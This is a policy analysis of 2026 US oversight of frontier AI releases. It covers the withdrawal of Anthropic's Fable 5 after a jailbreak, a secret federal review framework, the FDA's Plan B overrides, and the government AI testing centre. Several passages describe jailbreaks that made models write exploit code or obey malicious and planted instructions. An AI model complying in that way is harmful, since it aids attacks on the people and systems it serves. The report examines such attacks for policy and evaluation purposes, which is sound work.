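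According to DW, Reuters saw a letter in which Lutnick said that Anthropic had agreed to detect and fix security risks and to cooperate with the government. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives a longer list of commitments. The company promised government testers early access to its models and safeguards, staff to work beside them, quick warning of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for joint research. Anthropic describes these as partly a continuation of existing work, but it was in a weak position to refuse. The terms concern security, which is consistent with a security motive. However, Fortune (2026) reports that Lutnick also wrote on X that officials had been ensuring Fable's "alignment" with U.S. interests. That sounds as if they were checking whether the model served those interests, though it may only have been a politician's description of a technical repair.

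### How serious was the jailbreak?

Nearly all the technical evidence comes from Anthropic, which had the most to lose. By its account, Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how an attacker could use one of them. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models.

| Model | Could it do what Amazon's report described, in Anthropic's tests? | Known U.S. restriction in June 2026 |
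|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Yes, with the jailbreak | Closed to foreign nationals, 12–30 June |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Yes | None |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | Yes | None |
| Kimi K2.7 (Moonshot AI, China) | Yes | None |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | It could write the attack code | None |

If the tests are right, the government withdrew one model for something that at least three others could also do. Anthropic argued that withdrawing every model with a narrow jailbreak would stop new releases across the industry, because nobody knows how to make a model that resists all such jailbreaks.

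Officials could fairly hold Fable 5's safeguards to a higher standard than GPT-5.5's. Fable 5 is Mythos 5 behind safeguards, so anyone who got past all of them would have a model that, by Anthropic's own description, finds and exploits flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Even a fully jailbroken GPT-5.5 could not do that. RANE (2026), a risk-analysis firm, reported that the White House was worried about China's access to Mythos 5. An official also complained to Axios that Anthropic had known a jailbreak was possible and had released the model anyway.

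The disagreement is about how far Amazon's technique got into the safeguards. Anthropic had deliberately set its classifiers to block many harmless requests, so an attacker who got slightly past them would reach only routine security work, far from anything dangerous. The company says Amazon's technique got only this far. It adds that the U.S. government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before the launch without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that opens up a wide range of dangerous abilities.

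The way the episode ended suggests that the hole in the safeguards was small, although an official who heard about it on a Thursday could not have been sure that there were no others. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. If exactly 99 percent of attempts failed, and attempts were independent, someone who tried 100 times would still have a 63 percent chance of getting through at least once. Anthropic says that anything that got through would not be detailed enough to help an attacker, and it monitors for misuse. The government accepted this fix, which reduced the risk but did not remove it. Anthropic also reports that the Commerce Department's AI testing center, CAISI, found both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If the old ones were that strong, the 90-minute deadline is hard to justify.

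No agreed scale existed for rating how bad a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since proposed one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies. It would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy the jailbreak is to find. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would score close to zero on the first measure. A published scale would make it much harder for officials to treat two companies differently without anyone noticing, but the government would be using this one to judge the companies that are writing it.

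### Why officials acted

Officials told Axios that Anthropic had failed to "honor" the June order. The order was a week old when Anthropic launched the models, and the framework that would tell companies how to take part in the voluntary scheme did not exist until the end of July. Anthropic says the government had explicitly approved Fable's release. Even if officials did not approve it, they were faulting the company for skipping an optional step.

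A worry about foreign access explains some features of the directive better. The White House said officials had threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that Anthropic had given Mythos to an organization abroad with ties to the Chinese Communist Party. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the organization was a global telecom company and that Anthropic had withdrawn its access without needing a threat. The worry could explain why officials used export law and why they included Mythos 5, even though the jailbreak Anthropic described was of Fable. It doesn't explain the urgency that Friday, since the telecom company had already lost its access.

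Amazon had invested in Anthropic and sold access to Claude through its cloud business, but it also made its own AI models, so a shutdown would both cost it money and hurt a rival. Axios reports only that Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, expressed concern, not that he asked for a shutdown. His motive matters little to whether the finding was accurate, because Anthropic tested the technique and agreed that it worked. It might help explain why he took the finding to a cabinet secretary.

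Axios' sources also described simple dislike. One said that Anthropic and the administration "speak in different languages", and suggested that if nobody could make the models jailbreak-proof, an attitude fix might be enough, so that "everyone feels safe, secure and happy". Officials were also annoyed that Anthropic had enlisted a cybersecurity expert they considered a "radical Democrat", but Anthropic did so after the models went offline, so this cannot have caused the directive. Vetting that depends on whether officials feel respected isn't neutral, since a more tactful company with the same model would get a different result. But a source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had at first refused to treat Amazon's report as a real problem. The source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the issue. If Anthropic did refuse, a regulator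 of any party might have acted more harshly, because it would have had less reason to expect a quick repair.

The most damaging theory is that the government was punishing Anthropic again, after the Pentagon had excluded the company. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* said it was hard to tell a safety decision from "an attempt to crush a company it dislikes". A White House official told Axios that the Pentagon fight was completely unrelated. The administration had also been repairing its relations with Anthropic that spring, did not restrict the company's other models and ended the restriction in under three weeks. Anthropic called the directive a misunderstanding, though it had good reason to be polite because it wanted its products back.

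On this evidence, officials may have wanted to punish Anthropic, but this is less likely than in the Pentagon case, where the president and the defense secretary publicly attacked the company's politics. A hurried reaction by officials who already distrusted the company fits the facts better. This is still a guess, because all the officials who explained the decision to Axios spoke anonymously and no court has examined their reasons. Just Security pointed out that the Commerce Department could end the speculation by publishing what the threat was, how a company could remove it, and whether other models had the same weakness.

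### OpenAI's limited launch

On 26 June, OpenAI announced that it was starting the release of its new model, GPT-5.6, with "a limited preview for a small group of trusted partners", at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this bad news and said the company had planned an open launch. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, includes both statements. It also quotes an Axios report of 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

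The delay counts against the theory that officials only restrict companies they dislike. OpenAI signed a deal with the Pentagon hours after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, and Altman met Trump at a G7 gathering nine days before the limited launch. Officials still held back OpenAI's product for about 12 days. On 26 June the two companies' most capable new models were in a similar position, since Mythos 5 became available again to approved American organizations that day.

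However, the government sent OpenAI a request before its launch, and the company kept selling GPT-5.5 to everyone, whereas it sent Anthropic an order after its launch, and hundreds of millions of people lost access to Fable 5. Timing explains part of the difference, because officials could not ask Anthropic to delay a model it had already released. They may also have learned from the first case that a request causes less disruption.

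A request was probably enough because of what had happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier. The Center for American Progress is certain that OpenAI "took note". That is a natural inference, although OpenAI may also have agreed that caution made sense for such a model. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that such limits could help Chinese developers, who would keep selling competing models in the meantime.

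The delay also gives some idea of how long a full review could take. If a company gave the government 30 days and its partners another 12, the public would get the model six weeks after the government did.

### The unpublished framework

At the end of July, officials finished the framework that the June order called for, and they decided not to publish it. On 4 August they showed it in Washington to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Forlini (2026) reported that only a select group would know the details. According to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026), officials at the meeting also promised a public event to promote the framework.

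Outsiders know the framework's contents through people who attended White House briefings and talked to reporters. Protect Democracy's filing collects these reports. The framework covers closed models, whose weights the developer does not release, with advanced capabilities that could threaten national security. It apparently defines neither standard clearly. During a review of up to 30 days, the developer holds the model in a high-security environment, logs all access to it and restricts its own employees from using it. That restriction would burden a laboratory that relies on its newest model to write its code. Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review, so a company may find it hard to know whom to argue with.

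Open models, whose weights anyone can download, are exempt. The exemption fits the administration's wish to support open models better than its stated concern about cyberattacks. It has a practical basis, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have copied, and many of the best open models come from China, where an American framework has no force. But a government that reviewed only for danger would have more reason to examine a dangerous American open model than a closed one, because it could not withdraw the open model later.

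Smaller companies objected that the largest ones had read the rules and they had not. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) attributes the objection to a left-right coalition of more than 25 organizations, which thought that secrecy entrenched the biggest laboratories while everyone else worked without knowing the rules. The coalition, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, had written to Trump on 9 September asking him to publish the framework (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). Semafor had earlier reported a worry in the industry that companies left out of the briefing might not volunteer because they did not know what they would be volunteering for.

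The charge is weakest for developers of open models, since they have nothing to do under the framework. It is stronger for a small company building a closed model. Under the June order, the company can ask officials whether its model is covered, but only once development has begun, and it can't plan its budget around a threshold it has never seen. The effect resembles regulatory capture, though there is no reported evidence that the large companies asked for the secrecy. Trusted partners also gain an advantage, because a security firm that gets a powerful new model several weeks before its competitors do can sell a service they can't match.

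Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that opposes what it sees as authoritarian tendencies in government, requested the documents from four federal offices under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) argues on the group's behalf that an administration with a history of retaliating against AI companies should not expect the public to trust it blindly. Later in September the two sides agreed on a narrower request, but the government then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

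The refusal came on 30 October. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the index that the government had to provide, which lists 30 records and 60 pages:

- the framework itself, seven pages long and dated 31 July;
- a seven-page draft of an executive order on AI security, dated 24 May, which is the only record the government cites on its legal authority;
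- 28 messages, nearly all emails, that told AI companies which trusted partners officials had cleared.

The messages date from 25 June to 17 September. The first went out a day before GPT-5.6 and Mythos 5 reached their approved users and five weeks before the framework was finished, so officials were already deciding who could use new models without settled rules for doing so. The government says the partners' names came from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted. If so, officials were mostly approving the companies' own customers rather than adding favorites, which is mildly reassuring. But they could still have removed a customer for a bad reason, and the index would not show it.

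The government claims that releasing the framework could cause "grave damage to national security". In August a White House official had given a different reason for the secrecy, saying that even if things are unclassified, "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The two explanations are hard to reconcile. The June order calls for a classified test but not a classified framework. Some of the seven pages may describe the test, or officials may have classified the document after August. But a school can keep its exam questions secret and still publish the pass mark and the rules for appeals. A description of who conducts a review and how a company can challenge the result seems unlikely to help a criminal.

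No court had ruled on the government's reasons by early November, and by the start of December there were still no reports of a ruling or a published text. A judge who doubts the reasons can read the document in private. A letter from senators, published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), asked the administration to explain its standards for restricting models in an unclassified reply, with a classified annex if necessary.

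### Voluntary review and de facto licensing

The administration defends the framework by arguing that the cyber risk is urgent, that taking part is voluntary and that companies choose their own release dates. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) notes that officials have stressed that the framework is voluntary and presented it as a balance between American leadership and security.

The argument from urgency is strong because a model that can break into computer systems better than nearly any human expert could do serious harm within days, and Congress had passed no law to deal with one. Giving defenders a few weeks to repair their systems is a sensible precaution whoever is president. A White House official said of the June directive that "our hands were tied" and that the administration had not wanted it. But urgency is a much better reason for acting before the rules are ready than for keeping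 them secret afterwards.

Companies choose their release dates only in a narrow sense. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on 26 June, but in a limited form it had not planned, and reporters described the later broad launch as something the government had allowed. Anthropic chose its date, but its models were withdrawn three days later. Neither company broke a published rule, so other companies could not learn from these cases which rule to follow. Their safest course is to agree to whatever officials request, much as broadcasters dropped a program to protect a license they would almost certainly have kept.

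Critics call this de facto licensing, because the review is nominally voluntary but companies dare not skip or overrule it. Adam Conner, who wrote the Center for American Progress article, argues that the order, the directive and the GPT-5.6 delay together amount to a licensing system, though no single step created it. In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that the public still did not know, among other things, which models the framework covered or who had access to it. He accepts that the action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. He fears that a president could misuse the power, for example by giving the Republican Party early access to a new model before an election and denying it to the Democrats. There is no evidence that anything like this has happened, but nobody outside the government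 and the companies could check.

Free-market critics had predicted something similar before Trump signed the order. The James Madison Institute warned that even a well-intentioned regulatory choke point "will inevitably become a tool of political power". Transformer, which is more sympathetic to regulation, called the result the worst version of a licensing regime, because officials acted after the release, without a formal test or agreed threshold.

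These critics disagree about what should replace the current system. Conner wants Congress to give the president a clear, temporary power to restrict dangerous models, including open ones. Officials would have to disclose its use, courts could review it and Congress might be able to overturn it. Anthropic similarly says the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a transparent law that applies equally to all developers. The James Madison Institute wants no new legal power. It prefers an arrangement, proposed by the policy writers Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier, in which companies share unusually capable models with CAISI a few weeks before release.

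The institute's proposal closely resembles the voluntary review in Trump's order, so the events of June are a problem for it. Review stays voluntary only if officials have no other law to use against companies that decline, and the Commerce Department found one within ten days. Just Security argued that courts would quickly block a mandatory permit system that had no basis in statute. That may be right about an openly declared system, but courts may never rule on a private letter that takes effect in 90 minutes and that the company would rather settle than fight.

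Conner's proposal depends on courts acting faster than they usually do. Judge Lin suspended most of the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic 27 days after officials announced them, which is quick for a federal lawsuit but longer than the 19 days Fable 5 was offline. A law that let companies go to court but set no deadline for a ruling would leave most of them with the same choice as before, because a competitor would have released a better model by the time they won.

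## The morning-after pill, 2003 to 2013: officials who overruled drug reviewers

The officials who held back AI models in June 2026 left almost no public written record. By contrast, staff scientists at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides what medicines Americans can buy, put their reviews in writing. In the case of the morning-after pill, those reviews and sworn testimony led a judge to find that two administrations, one from each party, had let politics override the evidence.

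Plan B is a "morning-after pill" that can prevent pregnancy if a woman takes it within 72 hours of sex. It works best in the first 24 hours, so a woman who has to find a doctor first may get it too late. The FDA approved it as a prescription drug in 1999. In April 2003 its maker applied to sell it to anyone without a prescription.

### How a drug loses its prescription requirement

A drug needs a prescription if people cannot use it safely without medical supervision. A company that wants to drop the requirement has usually already proved that the drug works, so it mainly has to show that people can use it safely on their own. One study tests whether they understand the label, and an "actual use" study tests whether they then take the drug correctly.

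*Food and Drug Administration* (2005), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, describes how the FDA usually decides whether to let a prescription drug be sold over the counter. Two offices in the agency's drug center review the first drug of its kind proposed for this switch. They can ask committees of outside experts to vote in a public meeting, though the agency need not follow the vote. The directors of the two offices sign the decision if they agree, and otherwise it goes to the head of the Office of New Drugs.

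The center's director can overrule all of them, and the FDA's commissioner can overrule the director. An override is therefore lawful, and it can be well meant. In 1998, for example, the director approved thalidomide for leprosy, overruling staff who worried about its misuse.

### The refusal of 2004

In December 2003 two committees, meeting jointly, voted 23 to 4 to let Plan B be sold over the counter. They also voted 27 to 1 that the results of the company's use study applied to all likely buyers, including adolescents.

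The panel was not chosen to favor the drug. Judge Edward Korman's ruling in *Tummino v. Torti* (2009), a lawsuit over Plan B, recounts testimony that the commissioner's office had proposed its own candidates for one of the committees. Sandra Kweder, deputy head of the Office of New Drugs, said that many of these candidates were active opponents of abortion, and that several people the commissioner's office appointed had little experience of drug trials.

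On 15 January 2004, before the reviews were finished, Steven Galson, the drug center's acting director, told the reviewers that the commissioner's office recommended refusal. By April both review offices favored approval, as did John Jenkins, the head of the Office of New Drugs. On 2 May Galson emailed a pediatric specialist at the agency for help with wording about adolescents' cognitive development, and on 6 May he signed the refusal himself.

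Galson's stated reason was a lack of data on young adolescents. Only 29 of the 585 people in the use study were aged 14 to 16, and none was younger. He argued that younger girls are more impulsive, so nobody could assume they would behave like older ones, and he feared that easy access might lead them to take more sexual risks.

The sample of younger girls really was small. Plan B then came as two pills to be taken 12 hours apart. Of the 22 girls aged 16 or under who used it and reported back, 18 (82 percent) took the second pill on time, compared with 78 percent of older users. But with only 22 girls, the true rate could be anywhere from about 61 to 93 percent. One FDA reviewer, who was otherwise inclined to approve the drug, also thought there were too few girls to judge its effect on risky behavior.

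The other reviewers had examined five further studies, with more than 11,000 participants, about 1,000 of them aged 16 or younger, and concluded that easier access did not increase unprotected sex or sexually transmitted disease. Galson objected that participants in some studies had received more instruction than a shopper would. The staff had already checked this for the two largest studies and found that the instruction was a summary of the package leaflet.

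### How the auditors looked for a motive

An official could honestly have agreed with Galson, so the scientific dispute does not reveal a motive. When 48 members of Congress, mostly Democrats, asked for an investigation, GAO examined how the FDA had reached the decision, rather than who was right about adolescents, and compared it with the agency's 67 other decisions on such switches from 1994 to 2004.

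| | The other 67 applications | Plan B in 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Who signed the decision letters | The usual officials, on all 93 letters | The drug center's acting director |
| Refused after a committee recommended approval | Never | Yes |
| Refused because of adolescents' cognitive development | Never | Yes |

The FDA refused 14 of the 68 applications and later approved eight of those, so refusing Plan B was not unusual in itself. The agency also did not always follow its committees. It approved the painkiller Aleve against a committee's advice, but only after the company had changed its application to meet the objections. The Plan B decision stood out because of who made it, when, and why. Galson told the auditors that his rationale was unprecedented for a switch to over-the-counter sale.

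The FDA replied that senior managers naturally take an interest in controversial drugs. This is fair, because Plan B was the only contraceptive among the 68, and an honest manager would also have expected controversy over it. But the FDA's examples of similar involvement, thalidomide and the abortion pill mifepristone, were both prescription drugs.

GAO reported conflicting accounts of when the decision was made. Four senior officials, including Jenkins and the directors of both reviewing offices, said their superiors had told them of the refusal months before the reviews were complete. Galson said he was "90 percent sure" in January but decided only in the last few weeks. A manager may lean one way early, but Galson was still collecting support for his reason four days before he signed, which resembles the Commerce Department's search for a rationale for its census question.

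The auditors called the process "unusual" but made no stronger judgment. They had not examined contacts between the FDA and the rest of the government, and the agency could not produce records of some internal communications. Mark McClellan, the commissioner at the time, did not answer their written questions, though he commented that he had acted in his usual way. Their method could show that officials had treated Plan B differently, but it took sworn testimony to learn more about the reasons.

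### Delay, and a deal with the Senate

The company applied again in July 2004, this time to sell Plan B without a prescription only to women 16 and over. By early 2005 Galson was ready to approve nonprescription sales to women 17 and over. Lester Crawford, the acting commissioner, took the decision away from him, and apparently nobody at the agency worked on the application for the next seven months.

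Two Democratic senators, Hillary Clinton and Patty Murray, blocked Crawford's confirmation as commissioner until the health secretary promised action by 1 September 2005. The Senate confirmed Crawford in July, but in late August he postponed the decision again, to ask the public whether the FDA needed a new regulation before it could allow one drug to be sold under two sets of rules. Susan Wood, the agency's head of women's health, resigned in protest. Later that year she told reporters that the refusal had gone against a consensus of "all the review levels below", according to the Los Angeles Times' *FDA's Actions on Pill Faulted*.

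The FDA received about 47,000 comments and concluded that it did not need the regulation. On 31 July 2006, the day before the Senate hearing on Crawford's successor, the agency announced that it could approve sales to women 18 and over within weeks. Five days earlier, its lawyers had told Korman that the law did not clearly allow it to set an age limit.

The senators applied political pressure too, and it worked. They asked for a decision, not a particular result, although they presumably hoped for approval. The episode suggests that the agency's timetable no longer depended on the science for either side.

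### What the witnesses said in court

Advocates of wider access to the pill sued in January 2005. Judge Korman, a Reagan appointee, thought their evidence of bad faith was strong enough to justify looking beyond the agency's own file, as the Supreme Court did in the census case. He relied on sworn testimony from FDA officials.

Kweder testified that Janet Woodcock, one of the agency's most senior officials, had told her that the White House was involved in the decision. Florence Houn, who ran one of the two reviewing offices, said Woodcock had described refusal as the only way to "appease" the administration's constituents. According to Jenkins, Galson said he was not sure he could keep his job if he did not go along, and Wood remembered a similar conversation.

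These witnesses were reporting what others had told them. Galson had told the auditors that nobody directed him to reach a particular result, and the testimony does not establish what anyone at the White House asked for. Still, four senior officials gave consistent accounts that embarrassed their own agency. The FDA offered no evidence to rebut them and invoked a legal privilege to withhold its internal deliberations from the plaintiffs. Korman concluded that the agency had acted in bad faith and in response to political pressure.

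Korman was more cautious about the remedy. He ordered the FDA to let 17-year-olds buy the drug, because the agency had already accepted that they could use it safely. The FDA had justified the limit of 18 by saying that shops were used to checking for that age, but Korman thought pharmacists could also check for 17. He sent the question of access for younger girls back to the FDA. He thought a judge should not decide whether 11-year-olds can safely take a hormonal drug, and he expected the new president's appointees to assess the evidence fairly.

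### The second override

The new president was Barack Obama, a Democrat. In 2011 the FDA's reviewers concluded that a one-pill version, Plan B One-Step, was suitable for sale without a prescription to buyers of any age. Commissioner Margaret Hamburg read the evidence and agreed. On 7 December Kathleen Sebelius, the health secretary, ordered her to refuse approval. The New York Times reported that no cabinet member had publicly overruled the agency on such a decision before.

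Sebelius gave nearly the same reason as Galson. She wrote that the company's studies did not cover every age at which girls would be able to buy the drug, and that about 10 percent of girls can become pregnant by age 11. Obama defended her the next day, saying that a 10- or 11-year-old should not be able to buy such a drug "alongside bubble gum or batteries".

Korman rejected this argument in *Tummino v. Hamburg* (2013). The FDA had told the company that its study did not need a minimum number of girls aged 11 to 13, because so few of them seek the drug. Fewer than 200,000 American 11-year-olds had begun to menstruate, and fewer than 3 percent of girls under 13 were sexually active. If that rate holds for these 11-year-olds, the secretary's concern applied to at most about 6,000 girls. It did not explain why she also refused access to girls of 14, 15 and 16, whose ability to use the drug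 she had not questioned.

Korman also compared Plan B with other drugs on the shelves. The FDA had approved the diet pill Alli only for adults, because teenagers are still growing, but it relied on a warning label, and a teenager could buy the pill in any shop. It had also relied on a label for the heartburn drug Prilosec, whose safety in adolescents had not been established. Plan B had no known serious side effects but was more tightly controlled than either drug.

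Korman called Sebelius's motive "obviously political". The evidence for that is thinner than in 2009, since no witness described her reasons. He relied on the approach of the 2012 election, the opinion of outside experts and her failure to submit any statement to the court. A secretary who sincerely worried about 11-year-olds, as many parents would, might also have refused. But he also held that her reasons were too weak to justify the refusal whatever her motive, so the ruling does not depend on his view of that motive.

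On 5 April 2013 Judge Korman ordered the FDA to allow sales without a prescription or an age limit. The day before the government appealed, the agency instead approved a new application to allow sales to girls and women aged 15 and over who could show identification. RAPS, a professional society for specialists in regulation, reported that Korman called this "a sugarcoating for FDA's appeal". The government dropped the appeal in June, and Plan B One-Step went on sale without either restriction.

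### What made the overrides provable

Galson's memorandum explaining the refusal is calm and coherent, and in it he wrote that he had not considered the propriety of teenage sex. Jenkins had signed his own review two weeks earlier, so a judge could compare the two documents. The review addressed the shortage of young participants point by point, and it described moral worries about adolescents as real but separate from the legal question. If the staff had advised Galson only in conversation, his memorandum would be the main record of the decision, and a reader would have little reason to doubt it.

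The narrow legal test also helped. The FDA may consider only whether people can use a drug safely and effectively without supervision, so an official who objected to the pill on moral grounds had to justify refusing it with claims about data, which others could check. A broader test, like the "public interest" standard in broadcasting, would have let the official refuse without making such claims.

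Officials can tamper with a written record. The draft minutes of an FDA meeting in May 2004 included a comment that the agency was treating Plan B inconsistently with other contraceptives. Someone later deleted the comment, for reasons Korman could not determine, but the plaintiffs had the draft. Staff reviews also contain value judgments. Jenkins argued that wider access would reduce abortions, which is a judgment about public health that an elected government may want to weigh for itself. Signed reviews let others distinguish the science from that judgment. To have the same protection, federal AI testers, who also face political pressure, would need to sign and date their findings before their superiors make a decision.

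An AI case would be harder to prove, because no regulator has made 67 similar decisions about frontier models. Someone also has to be willing to sue. Plan B's manufacturer never appealed the 2011 refusal. It told the court that it was in "active dialogue" with the FDA, and a company that needs the agency's approval for its other products might well prefer dialogue to a lawsuit. The case was possible only because FDA rules let any interested person petition for a switch to nonprescription sale and challenge the answer in court. Dozens of health organizations had filed such a petition in 2001. By the time the plaintiffs won, some of the girls who had joined the lawsuit were too old for the restriction to apply to them.

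## The US government's AI testing centre: who runs it, what it publishes and how it judges Chinese models

A small center in the Commerce Department tests AI models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. It is the nearest thing AI has to the FDA's staff reviewers, but it cannot keep a model off the market. Officials can still cite its results when they restrict a product, and businesses can use them to choose a supplier, so it matters whether anyone can quietly change or withhold the results.

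The Commerce Department created the center in November 2023, at President Biden's direction, as the AI Safety Institute. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement laboratory. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) describes the institute's first task as working with universities, companies and allied countries to develop scientific ways to assess AI risks.

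In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), complaining that others had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The center kept its work on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons, but the Commerce Department told it to guard American technology against "burdensome" foreign regulation and to help ensure "US dominance of international AI standards". Capacity's *Trump overhauls Biden-era AI Safety Institute to create new 'Innovation Centre'* cites a Wired report that staff had already been told to prioritize reducing ideological bias in the systems they evaluated.

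*Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) describes President Trump's September 2026 order that federal agencies say "superintelligence" instead of AI. The center then took its third and current name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

Companies submit models to the center voluntarily. OpenAI and Anthropic have worked with it since the Biden years, and on 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. In NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the center said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Companies often give it versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that its staff can see what the models can do without them. Within a week the announcement had disappeared from the government's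 website, and Reuters could not establish why (*Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, 2026).

The center has $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). If an employee costs $250,000 a year including overheads, the budget would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing.

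### Who runs it and what it may publish

In April 2026 the department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to direct the center, but he lost the job within days. MeriTalk, citing the Washington Post, reported that the White House had him removed after realizing that he had worked for Anthropic, which was then fighting the Pentagon in court. The Commerce Department's account is different. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) cites sources who said Burns was still going through the hiring process when the department picked Chris Fall instead. An official said the department had decided to move in a different direction.

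Accounts differ on whether Burns had started work, but the department gave no reason for dropping him, so it has not contradicted the Post's explanation. A conflict of interest could have been a legitimate reason, since Burns had recently worked at Anthropic and would have been judging its models. But agencies usually handle such conflicts by keeping the official out of the cases concerned, and nobody has reported that Burns's earlier work at OpenAI was an obstacle. If the administration later appoints someone from OpenAI or Google, the conflict-of-interest explanation will look weak.

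Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, resigned in July after about three months. The Commerce Department confirmed his departure and made NIST's director, Arvind Raman, acting head. Reports of the resignation offer no evidence of a disagreement over the June order that took Anthropic's models offline, which came during Fall's term. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* reported at the time that a permanent successor might arrive within weeks, but the center still had none in November.

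The reported pause on publishing matters more. On 9 June the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that officials had told the center to pause its public reports while the administration carried out Trump's June order on reviewing new models. The sources named Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of those officials, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. A White House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied the report and said that many agencies contributed to the president's AI agenda. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, took the report seriously enough to write to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, asking them to let the center publish "to the extent possible" (Budd, 2026).

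The center did publish two more evaluations in July, both of Chinese models. By November the Associated Press was describing it as having stopped publishing them. The pause may never have covered Chinese models, because Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 specifically tells the center to publish evaluations of them. Officials could defend treating Chinese and American models differently, since both Chinese models had already been released, while American companies hand over unreleased products in confidence. But the public would then hear about the weaknesses of Chinese models and much less about those of American ones. Under the June order, neither the government nor the companies have to release the results of a review or even say that one took place, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

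The last change is in who directs the staff. In October The Information reported a plan to move three senior officials from the center to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. In CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, an unnamed White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. A senior Commerce official, also unnamed, said Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier to help manage the center, which would be around the time Burns lost the job. In November two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the center.

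Trump could always influence the center, because he can fire Lutnick. Some supporters of the move argue that reporting directly to the White House could also bring the center attention and money. But informal pressure may leave no record. The auditors who examined the FDA's refusal of Plan B could compare what its staff had written with what their superiors signed. If a White House aide asks by telephone for a softer conclusion and the center's staff change the draft, auditors may have nothing to compare.

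### Testers who depend on the companies

Critics also worry that the center is too close to the companies whose models it tests. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) accepts that the center's security tests may be rigorous but argues that they are not independent of industry influence. Companies participate voluntarily, and the center describes itself as industry's "primary point of contact" in government. It also has few places outside industry to find experts, because nearly 70 percent of new AI PhDs take jobs in the private sector. Staff who came from AI companies, or who hope to work for one later, have a reason to avoid offending them. On this view, it was fair to question Burns's career, but the same concern would apply to almost anyone else qualified to run the tests.

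Companies can influence the center through joint projects too. In October 2026 Scale AI released a test of models' dangerous knowledge of chemistry, the first from its partnership with the center, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Meta, which makes AI models, bought 49 percent of Scale in 2025. OpenAI has asked the government to strengthen the center. It may want a competent examiner, or it may prefer a familiar one to a regulator with real powers.

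The staff have shown one sign of being willing to contradict their own department. In June they rated Fable 5's original safeguards as extraordinarily strong, although Lutnick's department had restricted the model over a flaw in them. But the public learned of this rating from Anthropic, which benefited from it, and staff who favoured the companies would have given the same rating.

The center faces political and commercial pressure to judge Chinese models unfavorably. The administration wants American AI to dominate, and the companies that supply the center with models compete with Chinese developers.

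### The evaluations

On 30 September 2025 CAISI published the first of these evaluations, which the AI Action Plan had ordered. It compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). The best American model scored highest on almost every benchmark and solved over 20 percent more of the software and hacking tasks. When the testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user) built on that DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to obey malicious instructions planted to divert them. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models did.

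| Chinese model | Published | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 and two others | September 2025 | Behind on almost every benchmark, and far easier to jailbreak |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot AI) | December 2025 | Best Chinese model so far, still behind leading American ones |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | About 8 months behind, but usually cheaper than a similar American model |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | July 2026 | Probably the best open model at its release, about level with an American model six months older |
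| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | July 2026, with Britain's AI Security Institute | Well behind the best American models at hacking |

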